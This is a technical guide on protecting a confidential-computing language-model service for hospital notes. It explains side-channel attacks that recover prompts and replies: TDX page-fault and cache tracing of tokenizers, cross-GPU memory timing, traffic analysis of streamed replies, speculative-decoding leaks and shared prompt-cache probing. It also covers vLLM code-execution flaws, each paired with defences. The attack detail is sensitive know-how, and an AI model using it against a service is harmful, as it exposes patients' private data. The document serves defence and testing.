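4. When the CVM touches another watched page, the host blocks the first one again and repeats the procedure.

The result is an ordered list of 4-kilobyte pages. To see which part of a page the program used, the host checks the CPU's cache, which stores data in 64-byte lines. TDX returns a dummy value when the host tries to read private memory, but the read takes longer if the CVM has that line in the cache. A second method uses Intel's TSX feature, which groups memory operations into a transaction and cancels it if they conflict with another access. The host learns from the cancellation that the line was in the cache, so it doesn't need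 a timer. On an old AES implementation often used as a benchmark, the TSX method recovered part of a key byte in all 1,000 runs, at about 89 milliseconds per run. Hornetz and colleagues found leaks in all three generations of Intel server CPUs they tested.

Intel has tried to prevent a finer method called single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the CVM after every instruction. When Intel's defence detects single-stepping, it lets the CVM execute a random number of instructions before the host regains control. Detection originally relied on how briefly the CVM had run. In 2024, Wilke and colleagues' TDXdown attack evaded this check by lowering the CPU's clock frequency. Intel then replaced the timing check with one that counts the instructions executed. Rauscher and colleagues found that CVMs on the same core share the state of the generator that picks the random number, so an attacker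 can predict it. Their attack, *TDXploit*, executes one step every 3.7 milliseconds. At that rate a million instructions take about an hour, so the attack suits short secret computations rather than whole notes. The researchers used it against OpenSSL's ECDSA signatures, the type whose one-time secret reveals the private key. According to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel plans a fix.

TDXploit also showed that the host can remove a CVM's data from the cache with an ordinary flush instruction and learn from the timing whether the data had been cached. The researchers used this method to recover a full AES key from 8,986 encryptions by a vulnerable implementation.

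The host can also learn about a CVM from performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions and cache misses. Gu and colleagues list two attacks that use these counters. TELESCOPE leaks data from TDX through the counters of a sibling core, and CounterSEVeillance targets AMD SEV-SNP. AMD's threat model explicitly excludes a hypervisor that monitors which pages a CVM uses, and Intel's excludes side channels in the processor's shared hardware.

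The function that blocks pages can't be turned off, even by customers who never need their CVM moved. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), a Google review, reports that 34,862 lines of code were added to the trusted firmware behind this function between versions 1.0 and 1.5, partly for moving running CVMs to other servers.

### From addresses to text

Programs often use their input to decide which table entry to read. A language model's embedding table, for example, has one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. With 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, a row takes up 8,192 bytes, or two memory pages. Row 9,259 starts 75,849,728 bytes into the table. An observer who sees the program read the page at that offset knows the token, even though the row is encrypted.

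In a GPU service, the embedding table is normally in the GPU's memory, behind the firewall, but the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and looks up their numbers, usually runs on the CPU. Many tokenizers use a hash table, in which a public formula assigns each piece of text to one of several thousand short lists. In an example from Hornetz and colleagues, "Hello" belongs to list 2,813. The program reads the first entry, "PAINT", which doesn't match, then reads the second, "Hello", and stops. The host sees reads of the page with "PAINT", the page with "Hello" and then a page that the program uses after every search. Anyone can download the model's vocabulary, so the attacker can work out which list the program searched and where it stopped.

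The attacker first has to find where the table lies in the CVM's memory. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.2 has 128,256 tokens spread over 2,175 pages, and locating one token on a page also locates all the others on it. For each page, the researchers sent prompts that repeated one of its tokens about 10 times and then about 20 times, and looked for a memory page whose number of reads doubled. This took 10 seconds per page, or about six hours in all. The locations remain valid until the program restarts.

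After this preparation, a prompt needs to pass through the tokenizer only once for the host to read it. The researchers tested 500 questions on each of two small models:

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Social Security numbers recovered from made-up profiles | 90.8% | 99.8% |
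| Complete credit card details recovered from the same profiles | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The profiles matter more to a hospital than the questions, because patient notes contain the same kind of identifying detail as the profiles. With tracing on, the tokenizer took an average of 62 milliseconds per question for Llama and 346 for Gemma, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

The tests used a CVM with one virtual CPU and also ran the model on the CPU. A service that tokenizes several notes at once would probably give noisier traces. The attacker also needs to send prompts to the victim's service while preparing the attack. If only the hospital can log in, the published method fails at that step, unless the operator obtains an account or controls a computer that has one.

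Access control is a weak defence on its own because another attack doesn't require the attacker to send any prompts. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park et al., 2026) targeted software that saves work by skipping inactive neurons, the units in a model that contribute nothing to the current token. The text determines which neurons are active, and therefore which weights the program reads. The researchers watched the CVM load the weights from the operator's disk and used the order of page requests to work out where each weight was in private memory. They then monitored 100 neurons in the model's first layer while it processed a user's prompt.

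Each token produced a pattern of active and inactive neurons. The attackers had their own copy of the model, so they could try likely next words until one produced the same pattern. They recovered prompts and answers with BLEU scores above 0.95, where 1 is an exact match. Their monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7 to 7.2 percent. A private fine-tuning add-on didn't protect the text much, although the attackers sometimes needed 400 neurons instead of 100.

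Jo and colleagues also considered a model split between CPU and GPU, assuming that the more active half of the neurons ran on the GPU, where the host couldn't observe them. On three of five models, 50 of the remaining neurons were enough for a perfect score. A fourth reached 0.90 with 400 neurons, while the fifth reached only 0.03. If the software company keeps the whole model on the GPU, there are no weight reads on the CPU for the host to observe with this attack.

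No published attack appears to have targeted a language model running on a confidential GPU. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) lists side channels in language-model inference among the open problems of confidential computing. The lack of published attacks gives the hospital some reassurance about the model's computation but not about the tokenizer, because a confidential GPU still receives its input from a CVM. Hornetz and colleagues expect their attack to work whether the model runs on the CPU or the GPU.

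The summary is also at risk when the CPU turns the model's output tokens back into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes how an attacker can reconstruct a local model's output from cache traces of this step, though on a computer without a TEE. *Spill The Beans* (2025) also used cache traces outside a TEE and recovered 80 to 90 percent of a random API key in one pass, but only about 40 percent of English text. Hornetz and colleagues probably got higher scores partly because the host can control page faults, which another program on the same machine can't do.

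The researchers notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025. Intel says customers should fix such leaks themselves. According to its security announcement *TDXRay* (2026), software inside the TEE can mitigate the attack if it follows Intel's guidelines for resisting side channels. The hospital should therefore ask the software company, not the hosting operator, what it has done about its tokenizer.

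### Power and electromagnetic signals

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions change with the work it does. In ordinary mode, the GPU also gives the host detailed readings of its activity. In *NVBleed* (2025), researchers used NVLink's performance counters and timing to tell 18 applications apart. Confidential mode turns these counters off.

The operator still owns the power supply, and its readings can show when the server is busy and for how long, which the network traffic also shows. The published work has not tested whether someone could recover text from a confidential GPU's power use, but power readings have already been used against CPUs. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites OOPS!, a 2025 attack that used remote power readings against Intel's SGX and TDX. Gu and colleagues also cite electromagnetic attacks on ordinary GPUs,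 which require equipment to pick up the emissions. Power and electromagnetic signals require the same decision about physical custody as an interposer, but the evidence that they leak text is weaker.

### Defences and their price

The hospital's client can pad each note to 4, 8, 16 or 32 kilobytes. The operator then learns which of the four sizes was used, at most two bits of information, instead of the note's exact length. If lengths are spread evenly between one size and the next, padding adds about a third to the data sent, which is a negligible amount for text.

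The CVM usually strips this padding before the model runs, so transfers to the GPU and the model's running time may still reveal the true length. To hide it there, the server would also have to pad the tokens, which takes extra computation. Padding the output takes even more. If summaries average 250 tokens and the server always generates 400, the GPU produces 60 percent more tokens than the summaries need. Padding the output is worthwhile for the hospital only if the length of a summary would reveal something sensitive.

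**Fixed-size batches.** The server can process the same number of notes at regular intervals and fill empty places with dummy notes. For example, a batch of 32 every two seconds handles up to 16 notes per second. If the hospital sends only four per second, three quarters of the places are dummies, and the average note waits an extra second for its batch. Each note in a batch must also be padded to the same length, or the operator can see the differences. A variant that needs fewer dummies changes the batch size on a published timetable, with smaller batches at night. The operator then learns the timetable but not the actual demand.

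**Constant-time code and oblivious memory.** Constant-time code follows the same instructions and reads the same addresses whatever the secret data are. Encryption libraries use it for keys. A tokenizer would be too slow if it read the whole table for every token, so researchers use oblivious RAM, which hides the entry a program wants behind random-looking reads. One type works as follows:

1. The program stores the table in a secret random order together with some dummy entries.
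2. For each lookup, it searches a small private store of recently used entries, always reading the whole store.
3. If the entry isn't there, the program fetches it from its random place in the table. If it is there, the program fetches an unused dummy instead.
4. When the dummies run out, it shuffles the whole table again.

The host sees a new random location for each lookup, even when a word repeats. The standard design shuffles a table of 400,000 entries about every 630 lookups, so one long note can trigger several shuffles.

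Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, measured how much this slows Llama 3.1's tokenizer. The lookups alone made it 3.6 times slower, and adding the shuffles made it 114 times slower. A different type of oblivious RAM made the tokenizer 19 times slower, and users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first token of an answer. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host can't see its memory accesses, made it 632 times slower.

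Because tokenizer tables never change, their own design can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle the used ones in the background. The GPU also starts on the first part of a prompt while the CPU tokenizes the next. In a TDX CVM with an H100, the first token took no longer to arrive than with an unprotected tokenizer on three of the four models tested, for prompts of typical length in real services. The design mainly requires extra memory for the copies and extra CPU work. It also covers the output table.

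The operator can still see the note's length and a rounded number of lookups. Lee and colleagues also leave out differences in instruction timing, and one comparison in their code still takes a different path depending on the data. The operator might exploit that path difference through single-stepping or performance counters, so the software company should ask whether its version has removed it.

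**Dedicated hosts.** If the software company rents the whole physical server, no other customer's program can observe the server's caches. The operator still can, because it runs the hypervisor and can start its own CVMs next to the service. A dedicated host costs little extra for an eight-GPU service that already takes all the server's GPUs, but a small service would pay for capacity it doesn't use.

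The software company can also make tracing harder. Restarting the tokenizer moves its table, so an attacker must repeat the six hours of preparation, although Hornetz and colleagues describe faster methods. Thousands of prompts that repeat a single token should trigger an alarm. The CVM can monitor its own performance counters for unusually many cache misses, but normal changes in load may hide an attack or cause false alarms. These measures are useful until an oblivious tokenizer is in place.

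### Testing for leaks before launch

The software company can take the operator's role by renting or buying a test server on which it controls the hypervisor. The test server should have the same CPU model, GPU, firmware and driver as the production server. Hornetz and colleagues have published their tracing tool, so the company doesn't have to build one for Intel servers.

The company should prepare two made-up notes that have the same length and number of tokens but different diagnoses. It then sends them in random order, perhaps 2,000 times in total, and records page faults, cache activity and the sizes and times of transfers through the bounce buffer. A program trained on half the recordings then guesses which note the service processed in each of the others. If nothing leaks, it should be right about half the time. With 1,000 test recordings, chance alone typically moves the score by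 about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, so a score of 55 percent or more is good evidence of a leak.

The company should also run the test with the protections turned off. If the program can't tell the notes apart even then, the recordings are too poor to show that the protections work. A second test with notes of different lengths shows whether padding hides the length all the way to the GPU. The company should repeat both tests whenever it changes the model, the tokenizer, the GPU driver or the CPU firmware, since a new shortcut in any of them can make memory accesses depend on the text again.

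## Limiting what other customers and network observers learn from timing

Some observers control nothing on the server. Another customer may rent a GPU in the same machine, and someone on the hospital's network or at its internet provider can record the encrypted traffic. The software company's other customers can measure how quickly the service answers them. They all see less than the hosting operator does, but the operator's promises don't bind them.

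### A customer on another GPU

GPUs in one server have separate processors and memory, but they all exchange data with the host's main memory. Those attached to the same CPU usually share its memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes there. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, used this shared circuit to learn about a language model on someone else's GPU:

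1. The attacker rents a GPU and runs a program on it that keeps reading the attacker's own buffer in main memory, timing the reads with the GPU's clock.
2. The victim's GPU writes data to main memory while its model generates text. A unit called the IOMMU, which confines each device to the memory it may use, translates the address of every write. If the writes cover many memory pages, the IOMMU runs out of cached translations and has to fetch more from main memory.
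3. These fetches compete with the attacker's reads at the memory controller, so the reads take longer.
4. The attacker notes when the reads slow down and when they recover. The interval shows how long the model was generating, and so roughly how long its answer was.

The attacker needs no administrator rights and never accesses the victim's data. While the victim wrote at a steady 4 gigabytes per second (GB/s), the attacker's reads took 80 nanoseconds longer when the writes covered a large area of memory than when they reused a small one. The difference disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. They inferred the competing fetches from this result and did not observe them directly.

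To turn durations into answer lengths, the researchers calibrated the attack on one run of a model and tested it on a fresh run. The rank correlation between estimated and true length was 0.99, where 1 means that the attacker ranks all the answers correctly by length. Results were similar for five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In these tests, the researchers had fixed the length of each answer in advance. When each answer instead ran until the model stopped generating, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80.

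An attacker can use the same measurement to tell whether a model refused a request, provided that its refusals are shorter than its answers. The attack worked best on a very small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, where it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.955. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of refusals caught and the share of ordinary answers classified correctly. On the 14-billion-parameter version, the attack scored 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs and failed in a third. It was unreliable on Llama 3.1 and useless on Mistral 7B, which rarely refused and answered most of the forbidden questions at full length.

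Other limits matter more for a commercial service:

- The attack failed on three of nine fresh runs because the attacker couldn't tell where one request ended and the next began. Requests less than about a second apart merged, so a busy server that handles many notes at once would defeat the published method.
- The victim has to write to main memory continuously. The models that leaked were too big for their GPU or set up as if they were, with some of their data kept in main memory.
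- A production setup that used vLLM, a common program for serving language models, and moved only its KV cache to main memory did not leak. Detection stayed at chance under four different loads, probably because the writes came in short bursts.

In a synthetic test, Song and colleagues saw no leak when the average rate was below about 2 GB/s. That figure comes from one run on one rented machine. On their own workstation, they could tell when a model was active even though it wrote less than 1 GB/s, so the software company shouldn't treat 2 GB/s as a safe limit.

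### How many flagged refusals are real

In the hospital's service, a refusal could reveal something about a note's contents, for instance if the model tends to decline notes about self-harm. But even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when refusals are rare. Suppose the service refuses 1 percent of requests, and the attacker misses 4.5 percent of refusals and wrongly flags 4.5 percent of ordinary answers. Among 10,000 requests, the attacker would flag about 96 of the 100 refusals and about 446 of the 9,900 ordinary answers. Only about 18 percent of the 542 flagged requests would be refusals.

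The score of 0.955 comes from 44 prompts, half of them refused, so it corresponds to two mistakes, which could be missed refusals, false alarms or one of each. Even if both were missed refusals, 22 ordinary answers are too few to show that false alarms never happen. By a common rule of thumb, no errors in n trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3/n, which is about 14 percent here. At that rate, only about 6 percent of the flagged requests would be refusals.

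An attacker who watches for weeks can learn whether a customer's refusals have become more common, even though they can't tell which requests were refused. False alarms average out over many requests, so a rise in the number of flags can indicate a rise in refusals.

### Confidential mode and the choice of server

The attacks in these tests crossed boundaries between processes, containers and user accounts. None of the tests used confidential mode or placed the attacker and the victim in separate virtual machines.

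Confidential mode probably makes the attack harder. Unless the server supports direct access to the CVM's memory, the GPU must send its output through the bounce buffer, and software that keeps reusing the same part of that buffer touches few pages. Song and colleagues found no usable signal in ordinary transfers that passed through a staging buffer. The attacker's program would also have trouble on a confidential GPU, which blocks a program from accessing memory outside the compute protected region once the program has accessed that region. An attacker could avoid this restriction by renting an ordinary GPU on the same host or by using only the CPU, since a CPU program also reliably detected another GPU's writes.

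The newer Blackwell method, in which the GPU accesses the CVM's memory directly, could make the attack easier again because the writes may cover many pages. The software company should test that configuration before relying on the bounce buffer's protection.

In the running example, the CVM uses all eight GPUs, so no other customer has a GPU in the server. Customers who rent only CPU time on the same host could still try the attack. The risk is higher for a smaller model on one GPU, because other customers could be using up to seven GPUs in the same server.

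The most effective remedy is to put customers on separate memory controllers. In Song and colleagues' two-socket server, a victim on the same controller lengthened the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for a victim on the other controller. The operator has to arrange this separation, which is acceptable here because the adversary is another customer. A two-socket server can separate only two groups of customers this way, so a company that needs one GPU may have to pay for every GPU on its socket. The researchers did not measure the cost.

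They also tested a software defence in which the victim always writes across the same 256 megabytes, whatever it is doing. This cut the accuracy of an attacker who retrained against the defence from 96 percent to the level of guessing. The defence constantly uses memory bandwidth, and its effect on a real service's speed is unknown. For the hospital's service, choosing a model that fits entirely in GPU memory is a precaution with less overhead, and it removes most of the writes.

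### Topics from streamed replies

An observer on the network can learn about a reply without being near the server. Chat services usually stream their replies, sending each new piece of text in its own encrypted message, and the size of the message reveals the length of the text inside. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which an 804-byte packet held three tokens. Each token came with 264 bytes of fixed data, which left 12 characters of text in total.

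In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of an AI assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53 percent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Some services have since started sending several tokens at a time, which obscures the length of each one, but the topic can still leak.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 models from major providers. They sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, and 11,716 unrelated Quora questions for comparison. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations using only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the time between them. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 percent if every money-laundering conversation ranks above every other conversation. The score was above 97 percent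 for 17 of the 28 models.

They then projected the results to a network with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, the classifier could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection has the same weakness as the refusal detector. When the classifier had to find half of the target conversations, its precision on four of these models fell from 100 to 10.5 percent. One false alarm would produce that figure if the test set had about 2,340 ordinary conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions. Even with no false alarms in a set of this size, the true rate could be 1 in 780, or about 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, but they also point out that an attacker could collect more training data or watch several conversations by one person.

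An observer of the hospital's traffic has an easier task than the one in this scenario, because they already know that every message concerns a patient. They need to work out which illness a reply describes, and there are far fewer than 10,000 candidates.

The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's blog post on the research, explains that OpenAI added a field named "obfuscation" to each streamed message and filled it with random text of varying length. Microsoft copied this on its Azure cloud, and Mistral added a similar field named "p". With the padding on, the score for one model on Azure fell from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, a level that Microsoft no longer considers a practical risk. Other providers declined to make changes or did not answer.

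A provider's fix doesn't necessarily protect the services built on it. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one, the large vendors' own chat pages. If a company builds its own chat page on a padded service, its web server often unpacks the padded messages and sends the text to the user one token at a time. The software company in the running example runs both the model and the web server, so it would have to add any padding itself.

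Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover whole conversations. Their attacker first sends sample questions to the same service and records the traffic. A model then writes a likely reply whose token lengths match the victim's traffic, and a second model guesses the question. The attacker sends the guess to the service, compares the traffic and repeats the process. In medical tests this recovered about 65 percent of the replies and 80 percent of the questions, by measures of text similarity. The figure for questions is less alarming than it looks, because the medical questions all followed one template. The samples that the attacker retrieved at the start already had a similarity in meaning of 0.94 to the victim's question, and the attack raised it to at most 0.96. Patient notes also follow templates, and the private information is in the parts that differ.

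*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, covering 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Using only the traffic from the replies, a classifier correctly identified 67 percent of the time which of six types of task the user had set. Guessing would score 17 percent. The classifier still scored 59 percent without message-size features and 60 percent without timing features, so a defence has to hide both. The researchers recorded the traffic close to its source and trained the classifier on examples from the same models, so an attacker on a real network would probably do worse. The six types are also broad, and the hospital's service performs only one of them, summarization.

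### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, which many services use to speed up their models, leaks information separately from token lengths. A small model or a simple rule guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one step. If the guesses are right, the server gets several tokens at once, and if the first is wrong, it gets only one. Common phrases tend to come out in groups and unusual words one token at a time, so the sequence of group sizes depends on the text.

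Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used these group sizes to identify medical questions. They sent 50 known questions to a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away, recorded the packet sizes and trained a classifier on them. With the model's randomness set low, the classifier identified the question behind a new recording in 77.6 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for guessing. At a high setting, its accuracy was 24 percent.

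In these tests, the attacker knows the exact questions. When the researchers rephrased the questions, accuracy in tests of three other speculation methods dropped to between 19 and 40 percent. In another test, the attacker trained only on questions about 50 common diseases and then had to name a disease with symptoms similar to the one in the victim's question. The attacker succeeded in 23 to 36 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for guessing from the same list.

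Padding individual tokens doesn't hide the group sizes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten medical conditions, so random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The last column shows roughly what an attacker could still learn with padding.

| Service | Accuracy from token lengths and groups | Accuracy from groups alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chat page | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface | 73% | 11% |
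| A custom chat page on top of GPT-4o | 92% | 11% |
| A custom chat page on top of vLLM with speculative decoding | 92% | 78% |

The last row resembles what the software company might build for the hospital. Turning off speculative decoding removes this signal, but it makes generation two to five times as fast, so without it the company would need more GPUs to produce the same number of notes. The company can instead hide the groups when it sends the text.

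### Sending a summary without a pattern

The software company can send text in several ways. The measurements in this table come from different attacks and models, so they allow only a rough comparison of the options.

| Option | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes per message | Wei and colleagues: identification of questions fell from 100% to 27% for the leakiest speculation method and to near chance for two others | Up to 8.7 times as many bytes of text |
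| Sending the tokens of 20 steps together | Wei and colleagues: from 100%, 65% and 49% to 52%, 9% and 11% | Text appears in jerks |
| Dummy messages at random times | McDonald and Bar Or: score for one model fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Padding every message to 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues: down to guessing | 230 times as many bytes of text |

The factor of 230 is manageable for text. A summary of 250 tokens is about 1 kilobyte. With one 1,024-byte message per token, the service sends about 250 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. Fixed sizes don't hide the timing, though, so an observer can still count the tokens in a group if they go out in separate messages a moment apart.

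The company can close this gap by sending messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals. Suppose the server sends a 1,024-byte message every quarter of a second, containing whatever text is ready and padding for the rest. If the model needs 30 milliseconds per token, a summary of 250 tokens takes 7.5 seconds and goes out in 30 messages, about 31 kilobytes in all. Each word reaches the doctor an eighth of a second later on average. The observer sees messages of the same size at the same interval for every patient and learns only how long they continue.

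The hospital doesn't need streaming, however. A doctor who reads the finished summary loses little if it arrives all at once, and Microsoft also recommends that users who worry about privacy use non-streaming replies. The server can pad the complete summary to a fixed size and send it, say, 12 seconds after the request, which is long enough to generate 400 tokens. The total time then no longer reveals the length. On average the doctor waits 4.5 seconds longer than necessary. This takes much less compute than generating dummy tokens, which the company needs only if it also wants to hide the length from the operator.

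All this padding has to happen inside the CVM, before encryption. If a load balancer outside the CVM released the messages at fixed intervals instead, the operator would still see the original pattern.

A virtual private network (VPN), which carries all of the hospital's traffic through one encrypted tunnel, helps against an observer on the local network or at the internet provider because it mixes many doctors' requests together. Whoever runs the far end of the tunnel can still observe the timing of requests. The VPN also gives little protection at night, when only one doctor may be using the service.

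### Response times and shared prompt caches

When two prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse the KV cache from the first and skip that part of the work for the second, so the first token of the second reply arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, anyone with an account can use this timing difference to test whether another customer has recently sent a prompt beginning with a particular text.

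The cache matches only from the start of the prompt, so the attacker must know or guess the text from its beginning. Patient notes are easier to guess if they all begin with the same instructions and a form with the patient's name. An attacker who knows the form can fill in a name, see whether the answer comes quickly, and then extend the guess piece by piece. Each guess also enters the cache, so the attacker can't test it again until the server discards it.

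The difference in speed is easy to measure under good conditions. In 100 trials on a local vLLM server, *InputSnatch* (2024) found no overlap between response times with and without a cached prompt. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reported some form of cache sharing at Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) found caches shared by all users at seven providers, including OpenAI.

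Most providers have since separated their caches by customer, but an intermediary can undo this. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found that customers who connected directly could not detect each other's prompts. Fahey then connected through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many model providers. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so the provider treated all of OpenRouter's users as one customer. Every cross-account probe at Groq found the other user's prompt in the cache, as did 4.8 percent at OpenAI. At Fireworks, the first token arrived after 0.386 seconds on average instead of 0.428, a statistically significant difference over 250 pairs of requests. The separation returned when users supplied their own provider accounts.

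Timing wasn't necessary at two of the three providers, Groq and OpenAI, because each reply includes the number of tokens that came from the cache. The software company should remove that number before a reply leaves its service.

The software company could make OpenRouter's mistake inside its own enclave if it serves several hospitals from one model. To prevent this, the server needs to identify which hospital sent each request and keep a separate cache for each hospital. If the serving software has no setting for this, the company can start every prompt with a secret random value that is different for each hospital, so that no two hospitals' prompts begin alike. This doesn't work for semantic caches, which also reuse answers to similar questions, so the company should switch those off for patient notes.

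Separate caches require little extra computation or storage here. With 20 hospitals, the server computes and stores the common instructions 20 times instead of once. The notes are nearly all different, so sharing them would rarely save any work. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes that customers share only the non-sensitive parts of the cache. The common instructions are a good candidate for sharing, provided that no patient data come before them.

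If each hospital has its own cache, one employee can still test what a colleague has sent. If that matters, for example because staff members are also patients, the company can keep a cache for each department or stop caching notes. The company can run Fahey's published test program with two accounts from different hospitals, then with two from the same hospital.

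## Finding and containing bugs in the software inside the enclave

A bug in the serving software can give other customers the notes themselves, not just the small clues they get from response times. If the bug lets an attacker run code inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM), that code can read plaintext, because the hardware treats everything in the CVM as equally trusted. The attacker could be another hospital's employee, a stranger on the internet or the hosting operator, which can open an account with the software company like anyone else.

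### What a measurement proves

Attestation relies on measurements, which are hashes of the software that an enclave loads. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how one signed report can cover a whole system. This service summarizes WhatsApp messages on AMD CPUs and NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential mode, and each layer of its software checks the next:

1. AMD's security processor hashes the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small temporary file system that the kernel needs while booting. This hash goes into the signed report.
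2. The temporary file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks it before use.
3. A program in the main file system checks the container that holds the application and adds the result to the evidence for the client.

Changing one byte in any of these files either changes the measurement or makes a check fail. The hospital can therefore tell which build is running, but not whether it is correct. A server with a known vulnerability still passes attestation as long as the verifier accepts its hash.

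Measurements describe the software at the time it was loaded. If an attacker takes over the server an hour later with a malformed request, the attacker's code exists only in memory and the measurement stays the same. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), who audited Meta's service for the security company Trail of Bits, also warn in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that an application escaping its container could make the CVM report false container measurements.

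### What the hospital's service has to trust

The software in the trusted computing base is much larger than the program that the software company wrote.

| Component | What a flaw could expose | Who might exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Guest operating system | Everything in the CVM | The operator, which supplies some start-up data |
| GPU driver and firmware | Keys for traffic with the GPU, data in GPU memory | The operator, or a program already in the CVM |
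| CUDA and machine-learning libraries | Notes and weights during computation | Whoever supplies the files that they read |
| Inference server | Notes of every hospital being served, the weights | Anyone who can send a request |
| Web front end | Notes as they arrive, the private key for connections | Anyone who can connect |
| Key-release service | The key to the weights | Whoever can change its rules |

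The key-release service normally runs outside the enclave, but it belongs on the list because a mistake in it can give the wrong machine access to the weights.

An inference server works on several hospitals' notes at once, so one flaw in it can expose all of them. An attacker who exploits the flaw can run code that reads the notes from the server's memory and sends them out over an encrypted connection, which hides the theft from anyone watching the network.

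The guest system also has to handle storage that the operator controls. Trail of Bits disclosed vulnerabilities in confidential computing systems that use LUKS2, a Linux disk encryption format, through which someone with access to the disks could extract confidential data and change what was stored. The operator always has this access, so a company that keeps its encrypted weights on the operator's disks needs to check whether its system is affected.

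### Recent flaws in an inference server

The inference server vLLM had several flaws in 2026 that could let an attacker run code. The most serious for a public service was CVE-2026-22778, which combined two bugs. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, vLLM answered an invalid image with an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems load programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, and this leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then use an overflow in a JPEG2000 image decoder to take control of the server.

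GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) explains that a link to a malicious video was enough to trigger the attack on a server running a video model. A default vLLM installation doesn't ask users to log in, and the attack was possible even on servers that required an access key. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.8.3 until version 0.14.1 fixed it.

Confidential mode would not have stopped this attack. It would probably have made the intrusion harder to notice, because the company's security tools can't search the CVM's memory from outside. Leaving out software the service doesn't need would have helped. The hospital sends only text, so the software company can choose a text model and remove the image and video libraries.

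The same applies to a flaw in how vLLM handled prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers that a client can send in place of text. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) reports that the server loaded these lists without sufficient checks, so anyone with an ordinary account could corrupt its memory, crash it and potentially run code. The software company can reject all requests that contain embeddings.

Other flaws involved malicious model files. Some models come with their own code, and vLLM has a setting that forbids running it. From version 0.10.1 until 0.18.0, two of vLLM's files ignored this setting, so a malicious model could run code on the server, according to NVD. The security company Rapid7 attributes this to incomplete fixes for two earlier flaws. In one of them, according to OSV (2026), the model's code ran while the server was starting. Another flaw of this type appeared in June. One of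 vLLM's security checks was written as a Python assertion, which Python skips in optimized mode (NVD, 2026). Version 0.22.0 fixed it.

An attacker can exploit these flaws by publishing a model and waiting for someone to load it. Confidential mode doesn't protect against this either, but measurements can if they include the model. The software company should keep its own copy of the model, record its hash and have the enclave refuse any other file. The original model could still be malicious, so the company has to assess that risk before it records the hash.

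### What auditors found in private AI services

Before launch, Meta commissioned two independent audits of its WhatsApp service, which, like the hospital's service, summarizes private text inside a CVM. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on one audit, according to its *Public Report* (2025), and Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on the other. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 49 findings, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits.

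Hess and colleagues rated eight of Trail of Bits' findings as high severity. Meta fully repaired six of them:

| Fault | What a dishonest insider could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Some start-up settings were not measured | Make Linux load a malicious library | Allow only listed settings with restricted values |
| Hardware tables from the host were not measured | Run code at start-up that changes the CVM's memory | Compare the tables with a measured hash |
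| The CVM did not check the GPU's report | Insert a fake GPU that records data and passes them to a real one with confidential mode off | Check the GPU before the service starts |
| Reports contained no random number from the client | Steal the connection keys once and reuse the old report indefinitely | Include the client's random number |
| Clients believed the firmware version in the report | Run old, vulnerable AMD firmware and claim a newer version | Compare with the version in AMD's certificate |
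| Clients accepted builds from any of Meta's logs | Register a malicious build in an unmonitored test log | Accept only specific logs |

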